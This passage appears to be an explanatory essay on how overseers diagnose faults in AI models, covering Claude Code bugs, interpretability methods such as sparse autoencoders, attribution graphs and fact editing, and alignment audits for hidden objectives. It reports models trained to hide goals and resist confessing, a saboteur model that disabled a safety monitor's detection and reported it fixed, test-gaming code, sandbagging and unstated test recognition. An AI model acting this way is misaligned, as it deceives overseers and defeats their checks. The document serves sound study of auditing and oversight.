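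The next change did contain a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it in later steps. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

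Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed it in most of the engineers' sessions, even when they tested the public version. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version that customers have.

Human and automated code reviews had also missed the bug. Afterwards, engineers gave two Claude models the faulty change and the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. Nobody could have found GPT-5.5's goblin habit by reading its weights in this way.

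The last change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing revealed no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after its release. Removing one line while holding everything else fixed is a what-if test in De Jong and De Haro's sense. It worked here without anyone having to explain how the line affected the model's computation.

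Other companies have published less. In May 2026, the head of OpenAI's Codex announced that the team had fixed two issues that could explain a recent decline in GPT-5.5. According to aiscroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI did not explain what the issues were. Customers who had noticed the decline therefore could not tell whether to change anything.

### Telling a software fault from a change in the model

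Public notices are often little help at first. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services but no cause eight minutes after it appeared. Meanwhile, an overseer can narrow down the cause by changing one part of the setup at a time. The table gives the expected results, judging from the Claude cases.

| What if the overseer… | Fault on the servers | Fault in the application | Change in the model |
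|---|---|---|---|
| used the same model on another cloud platform? | Answers often improve | No change | No change |
| sent the request straight to the model, without the application? | No change | Answers improve | No change |
| tried other models through the same service? | Some are worse too | Some are worse too | They work as before |
| repeated the request many times? | Good and bad answers mixed | Bad answers under particular conditions | The whole range of answers shifts |

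Trying the same prompt on another platform would have been especially informative in August 2025, because neither the stray characters nor the compiler fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. The comparison is fair only if both platforms run the same version of the model with the same settings. Repeating the prompt on the same platform gives weaker evidence, since a habit learned in training may also appear in only some answers.

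Finding a fault by repetition can also take many requests. When 0.8 per cent of requests were misrouted, an overseer would have needed to send 373 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, compared with 18 at the peak. Each request would have had to start a new conversation, because the routing was sticky. To recognise a bad answer as a decline, the overseer also needs answers to the same prompts from before the trouble began, so it is worth saving some while a system works well.

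The symptom sometimes suggests whether a fault was learned in training or comes from the software running the model. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes a developer's audit of 390,195 responses, in which the model's reasoning kept stopping at exactly 516 tokens. A learned tendency towards short reasoning would probably produce a range of lengths, so the exact figure suggests a cut-off in the software, though this is unconfirmed. Similarly, ChatGPT's mentions of goblins usually made some sense in context, as a learned habit would, whereas a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer does not.

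Researchers have developed more formal tests for whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one that can detect when a provider answers some requests with a compressed copy. Honest providers also run the same model in different ways, so a test that required identical behaviour would fail them all. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. All 26 ordinary honest services they tried passed, and the test took a few hundred requests, costing a few cents, to detect a provider that substituted another model in 10 per cent of answers.

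A failed test of this kind would not by itself show whether the model had been swapped or the server was badly broken, but a pass would give an overseer reason to check the application next. Both tests need a copy of the genuine model for comparison. Overseers can get one if the developer has published the weights, but Anthropic does not publish Claude's, so only the company and those it trusts with the weights could run them.

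## Tracing and editing a language model's internal computation

Interpretability researchers seek design understanding of a model's internals, such as how it stores habits like GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins. Two studies from 2025 show this understanding at its best. Researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model adds two numbers. Researchers at OpenAI found that strengthening a particular pattern in GPT-4o's activations made the model malicious.

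### From activations to features

Neurons, the small units that make up much of a language model's network, are hard to interpret because they typically do several unrelated jobs, according to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). One suspected reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

Suppose a model had two neurons and represented three concepts by the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). If both neurons have a value of 0.7, either the third concept is present or the first two are present together, and neither neuron's value distinguishes the two cases. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are patterns across many neurons.

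A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to find these directions. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, record the activations at one layer (one stage of the computation), and train the autoencoder to rewrite them as a sum:

activations ≈ constant + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a direction, and each *f* is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that direction is present. A common version of the training minimises

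penalty = (reconstruction error)² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

where λ sets the cost of using more or stronger directions. The second term is what makes the autoencoder "sparse", because it pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any given token. In the example with two neurons, the third pattern alone explains the reading with a total strength of 1, while the other two together need 1.4, so the autoencoder would choose the third. Without this term, it could rebuild the activations from directions that mean nothing to anyone.

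Features are learned directions in a model's activations. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most, so one that responds to passages about Texas is labeled "Texas". To test what a feature does, they add a multiple of its direction to the activations, or subtract one, while the model runs. This is called steering, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### From features to a graph

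A list of active features does not show how one feature leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues studied these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Like other language models, Haiku contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token.

The team first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to approximate the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls the model with this substitute a "replacement model". For each prompt, the researchers then added error terms for the difference between the substitute's activations and the real ones. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they show how much of the computation the features miss. The researchers copied the attention patterns from Haiku without trying to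 explain them.

The researchers could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They deleted the minor contributions and grouped similar features by hand to produce an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from prompt to answer.

For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". There is also a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips "Texas". Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers therefore fixed their labels and groups, then tested the hypothesis on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar question about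 Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Haiku can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. To see how, the researchers plotted each feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then traced the graph for 36 + 59. They found two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 57 leads to one for adding numbers near 36 and 60, which leads to one for a sum near 92. The other path works out the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table then indicates a sum ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

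When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the graph again for this conversation and found the same two paths behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Haiku learning the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and to add through many small adjustments to its weights, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method.

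An overseer who believed Haiku's explanation would probably still predict its answer to 36 + 58 correctly, so prediction tests like those of Mayne and colleagues would not expose the error in the explanation. The error can be found only by examining or changing the computation itself.

The feature for a 6 plus a 9 also responded to text with no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal Polymer. The journal's first volume is dated 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for a 9 plus a 9 changed Haiku's prediction for the year from 1995 to 1998. An engineer who altered this feature to fix an arithmetic error might therefore also corrupt dates in bibliographies.

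### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These successes are enough to show that a mechanism exists, but an overseer can't restrict a live system to prompts that produce readable graphs.

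Some of the gaps come from the method. When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in French, the graph omits a crucial step that changes which words the attention layers draw on. A later article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added attention to the graphs but left many questions about attention open.

The tests on the real model also have a weakness. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to inject the "synonym" features at six times their usual strength. The answer changed as predicted, but a model pushed that far from its normal state may not work as it usually does.

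### Editing facts without finding them

Researchers once expected to change a fact that a language model had learned by finding where it was stored and editing the weights there. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues developed a method for locating facts, called causal tracing, and a method for editing them, called ROME.

Causal tracing begins with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which one model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers then add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", which cuts the probability to 0.001. Next, they copy the original activations back in at one place in the network and see how much of the probability returns:

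tracing effect = (*p* restored − *p* noised) / (*p* original − *p* noised)

If restoring one layer brought the probability back to 0.40, the effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or about 43 per cent. A large effect suggests that that layer's activations carry the fact. On average, the effects were largest in the early and middle layers, so ROME edits the weights of one of those layers. It can make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

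Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two halves fit together for individual facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood, trying nine different layers. They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved:

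rewrite score = (*p* after − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before)

Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally not easier to rewrite there, although they should be if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

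These figures partly reflect how easy the task was. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Most of the difference between layers probably came from failures at the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left far more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

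Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one place can override what the model has stored in another. In their view, causal tracing shows where activations carry a fact, but where to intervene is a separate question. They tested only short factual statements in English, on two models that are small by current standards.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) examined whether a successful edit shows where in a model a behavior is located. They used Alpaca-7B, a small model whose attention layers are made up of 1,024 units called heads. An earlier method had picked out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

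Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads often did as well as the 16 chosen ones, which weakened the earlier evidence that those 16 had a special role in truthfulness. Both sets did about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 worked equally well when edited alone, and none of those 5 had stood out in the original search.

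An edit optimised in this way can probably install a behaviour in a part of the network that contributed little to that behaviour before. Similarly, a handbrake will stop a car whose accelerator has jammed, even though the fault isn't in the handbrake. Researchers therefore need more evidence than a successful edit to show that they have found a mechanism.

### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment offers more evidence of this kind. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

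In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice how to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. To find out why, they ran 44 prompts likely to bring out malicious answers through GPT-4o, and used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare its activations before and after training on the wrong advice.

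The researchers ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, steered the model with each of the top 1,000, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these, which had ranked tenth by rise in activity, responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play a rule-breaking role. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

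Some features' activity had risen more than the toxic persona's, but none of them made the final ten, which included a feature ranked 573rd by increase in activity. A large change in activity was therefore a poor guide to what controlled the behaviour, which fits the lesson from fact editing. The ranking gave the researchers a manageable list of candidates, but they had to steer with each one to learn which mattered.

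Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them less malicious. The researchers limited the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later reported similar results with four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

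Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many personas during pretraining, including malicious ones. On their account, a malicious persona makes bad car advice more probable, so training on such advice strengthens the persona and makes its other behaviours more likely too. Some evidence for this doesn't depend on steering. The feature's rise in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. References to a "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in the chain of thought of reasoning models that the researchers had rewarded for bad answers. Vetter and colleagues traced the features in their models to web documents about villains and domination.

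### Early warning and easy repair

The feature also provided early warning of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the proportion that were bad. Models became broadly misaligned when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or three-quarters of the code was insecure. With only 5 per cent bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test.

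In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to cheat on programming tasks. It too scored zero on the main test, even though its toxic persona feature was more active. Further tests found that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. This is a good result for a tool that a developer could run after every stage of training. However, the researchers already knew which feature to watch, because they had found it by studying openly malicious models.

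The misaligned model took surprisingly little training to repair. Wang and colleagues retrained the model that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1 per cent, which was a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 per cent, though that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

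This repair didn't use the toxic persona feature. An engineer who had never heard of the feature could have thought to train the model on correct examples after incorrect ones had caused the problem. Researchers got an explanation and a warning sign from the model's internals, but they made the repair by changing its training, as OpenAI mostly did for flattery and goblins. Wang and colleagues caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to reverse.

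Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a case in which tracing led more directly to a change. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1 per cent of them when the user first announced a harmful purpose. The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature, drawing the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent. A developer might not want this change, since it helps people who have said they intend harm, and might prefer to make the model refuse openly instead of giving a wrong answer.

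### A complete account or a useful one

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full account of how a model works. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the ambitious aim of specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as an outline of a computer program. In a 2021 paper from Anthropic, Elhage and colleagues compared this with recovering readable source code from a finished program. They hoped such work might also help people anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time staff work in this area, including Chris Olah, Leo Gao and Lee Sharkey.

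*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarises two posts in which the company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. For example, pruning the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. If Goodfire is right, researchers may be able to read many neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. However, testingthewaters points out that it is unclear whether this applies to commercial models whose designs are secret.

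Two leading teams have moved away from the ambitious aim of reverse engineering models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had turned to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Nanda (2025) said in a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that simple steering had countered this more effectively than more complex methods in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda wants researchers to check their methods on measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal, so they can tell whether they are making progress.

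Anthropic's own team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey, who had led the study of how Haiku adds numbers, attributes the change more to the models than to any failure of the older research.

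One reason to inspect models' internals is that overseers can learn less from what models write. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Anthropic wants monitors that inspect activations. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have done real harm or tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside a model when it acted. Anthropic is also continuing some basic research, including work on describing models at a higher level of abstraction than individual features.

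In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description. The method describes a model's internal states rather than mapping the connections between its parts. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, they checked these findings with other methods.

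For an overseer who has to monitor or repair a system now, the evidence favours the pragmatic side. Wang and colleagues could use one feature of GPT-4o as a warning sign while understanding very little of the rest of the model. But monitoring for a known pattern doesn't rule out unknown ones. Only a complete account of a model could, in principle, show that it contains nothing else dangerous, and nobody is close to having one for a large commercial model.

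### Which what-if questions have answers

Anyone with access to a model's weights can suppress a feature and see what changes. But the fairer test of understanding, by De Jong and De Haro's standard, is how well researchers can predict the effect of a change to the internals before they make it.

They can sometimes do this for a single prompt with a clear graph, as they did for Dallas. Such predictions are also fairly accurate across many cases of one simple behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often picks a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at that point, and the line ended in the injected word 70 per cent of the time.

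The effect of editing a feature is much harder to predict from its label alone. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and look almost identical. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect. The second turned out to concern the numerical codes that programmers use for colours.

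The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely each was to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.446 when it saw the texts and output words associated with each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each one connects to. These preliminary results suggest that a plausible label is little help in predicting what a feature will do.

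Researchers also struggle to tell whether a repair has removed something or only hidden it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). A developer who saw only the lower test scores could have mistaken this for a real repair. Examining the models' internal computation was therefore useful, although it did not supply a better repair.

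Researchers still cannot say what a model would do in a situation that nobody has thought to test, which is the most important question for safety. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively easy case because they knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it at will and were comparing a model before and after a brief period of training. When they ranked features without using the prompts that had revealed the misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100, but someone who did not know what to look for would have had to pick them out from the others on that list.

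## Searching for a model's hidden objective with different levels of access

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired aims or habits. Unlike the researchers who studied GPT-4o's toxic persona, auditors don't know in advance what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such audits can work by planting an objective in a model and asking four teams with different levels of access to the model and its training data to find it.

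### A model trained to please its grader

Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which predicts people's ratings and sometimes gets them wrong. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that would behave in whatever ways it had learned that reward models score highly, even when users would not want it to. They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented 52 reward-model errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate and underrating answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

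The researchers first continued Haiku's pretraining on invented documents, such as paper abstracts and company memos, that described the errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then used sample answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the errors, leaving out the other five. One of the 47 was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to such flaws. The researchers taught the model to hide its objective by training it to exploit this error and to withstand probing questions.

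A model that puts chocolate in recipes may simply have learned a habit. But if it has learned to seek high scores, it should also exploit errors that nobody rewarded it for exploiting. The researchers therefore measured

exploitation rate = answers that exploit an error / answers that offer a chance to exploit it

During the second stage, the model came to exploit the five held-out errors more often on average, although no training example in that stage did so. In another test, the prompt included a news article about a new error, such as a fondness for blocks of code, and the model sometimes added a needless code block to an answer about solar panels. It picked up such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to groups such as mathematicians, so the model was not merely suggestible. When the researchers trained a model without the invented documents,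 these behaviours were much weaker, which shows that knowledge of the errors helped produce them.

### Four teams and their routes

Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, including 4.5 million pretraining texts, about 450 of which came from the invented documents. One of these teams agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, which find features in activations. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only question the model. The model had an odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to attribute this habit to the exploitation of reward-model errors and list more than 90 per cent of those errors.

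| Team | Access | Route to the invented documents | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Questioning and features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no autoencoders | Questioning, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Questioning only | Never found them | over 14 | over 70 |

The only researcher on team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features activated. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that led to the documents about reward models. Team 2 first recorded the model's strange behaviors, then listed them in a prompt and found a similar feature.

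Team 3 used prefilling, in which it wrote the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. The prefills read like private notes on what not to mention. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. It found the documents by searching for a made-up name that happened to appear in two places, but it had already planned to search for "reward model" and "Oxford study".

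Team 4 identified less than 15 per cent of the behaviours and never found their cause. The team came close, for example when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. The model could list all 52 errors when someone asked it directly about the Oxford study, but nobody on the team knew to ask about it.

The times in the table are weak evidence of how much access to internals helps. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which the organisers split after one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. Team 1's time is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group. Team 2 took longer with autoencoders than team 3 did without them. Comparing teams 3 and 4 is more informative. In practice, team 3 studied the model only by questioning it, as team 4 did, so its main advantage was the training data, though the two teams also had different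 members.

### What data, questions and internals contributed

The researchers later tested the methods separately, this time knowing the answer. They used a small separate language model to search the training data for texts similar in meaning to team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. This search did not use the audited model, so a method that needs far fewer resources could have replaced the autoencoder in team 1's investigation. Keyword searches mostly failed unless the auditor already knew which words to try.

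Training data also lets auditors rule out explanations. Team 4 did not have the data, so it could not rule out that somebody had trained the model directly on each odd habit. With the data, the team could have seen that there were no examples of some of the habits.

Questioning the model worked best outside its usual role as an assistant, the role in which it had mainly learned to hide its objective. Crucial information about the errors appeared in 11.4 per cent of the results when the researchers had the model complete sentences about "the assistant" in the third person, and in 1.2 per cent when they had it write the user's side of a conversation.

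These methods may not keep working. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Both methods almost completely failed once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

The model's internals provided some information that text searches did not. Features related to reward-model errors were active in conversations where the model exploited an error, even when the text never mentioned AI. Text searches on such conversations usually failed. Two of these features were also among the 83 that were active at the start of the model's answer in more than 90 per cent of ordinary conversations, a list short enough for an auditor to read in an afternoon. However, Marks and colleagues had trained the autoencoder on the invented documents, which may have made the relevant features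 easier to find.

The replication used an autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. One of its 20 most active features responded both when the model exploited errors and when it processed the documents. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, so its usual label might have led an auditor to ignore it. The researchers did not run an auditing game to test this.

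Auditors still rarely find a model's hidden objective without its training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders* summarises work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on a method that describes activations in words. It reports that auditors using the method without the training data found a misaligned model's hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that this is four to five times the baselines' rate. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning a model revealed nothing about its secret loyalty unless auditors already knew whom it favoured, but that screening the training data flagged the examples responsible.

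### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B as its targets. They trained four versions to show each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

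Two of the four models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, and two from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

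The investigator agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its system prompt. In 12 of the 13 tool configurations, it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,000 runs. The table shows some of the results.

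| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results. Without the helper, the same questioning methods were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent barely used them. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never tried it. Much of the advantage of the best tools therefore came from the number and variety of prompts.

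One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent rarely found it by chatting, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the target model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated researchers from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confessing.

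The white-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped mainly on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents and given weak training against confession, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained on conversations and given the same weak training, success stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than without them.

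A likely reason is that training on thousands of documents about one subject leaves traces of that subject in a model's activations even when the prompt is about something else. Most of the white-box tools looked for such traces on generic prompts. For example, on a model trained with documents to oppose AI regulation, an autoencoder showed features for AI governance, and the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Even on this model, prefilling with a helper did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

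### Accurate evidence and wrong guesses

A tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent used tools too little and also followed false leads. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the target about a third as often as agents without them, and many of their tests concerned ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

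In other runs, the agent had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this behavior, but the agent reported sycophancy.

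Many users of Kieras and Bovair's control panel likewise failed to draw a conclusion that followed from facts they already knew. Checking a proposed explanation is easier than coming up with one, and most of these tools gave hints rather than explanations. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may need less help. Haiku 4.5 was released in 2025, so its failures are weak evidence about what current models could do with the same tools.

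### Finding saboteurs before release

In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported a blind test of the kind of audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and included two benign models in the test. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed.

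Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, using the same settings as a real audit. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models and got all of them right. He put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Someone guessing at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, or 1 in 10 if they knew there were three saboteurs.

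The automated report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. For the other two, the summaries of individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence disappeared from the overall report. A calculation with invented numbers shows how an average can hide it. If 10 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for misconduct instead of 2, the average rises by only

10 × (10 − 2) / 2,100 ≈ 0.04

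The two benign models also behaved erratically, so a difference this small would not stand out. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

This audit succeeded without inspecting activations, but the conditions were favourable. The sabotaging models had not been trained to avoid detection, sometimes stated their aim in their written reasoning, and also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to catch, because each poor answer can look like an honest mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor, Black and colleagues, reports a December 2025 game in which auditors could not reliably distinguish models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, from benign ones.

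### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

In all these games, researchers planted a behaviour in the model, which may make it unusually easy to find. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their invented documents state the model's objective outright, whereas a real objective might emerge from many sources that never mention it. They also point out that they trained the model not to reveal its objective, which may make it harder to find than a real one.

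How researchers plant a quirk in a model can determine whether a tool detects it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of white-box tools still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers added them during one of a model's normal training stages, which is closer to how a real fault might arise, and harder still when a model learned them by imitating another model's answers.

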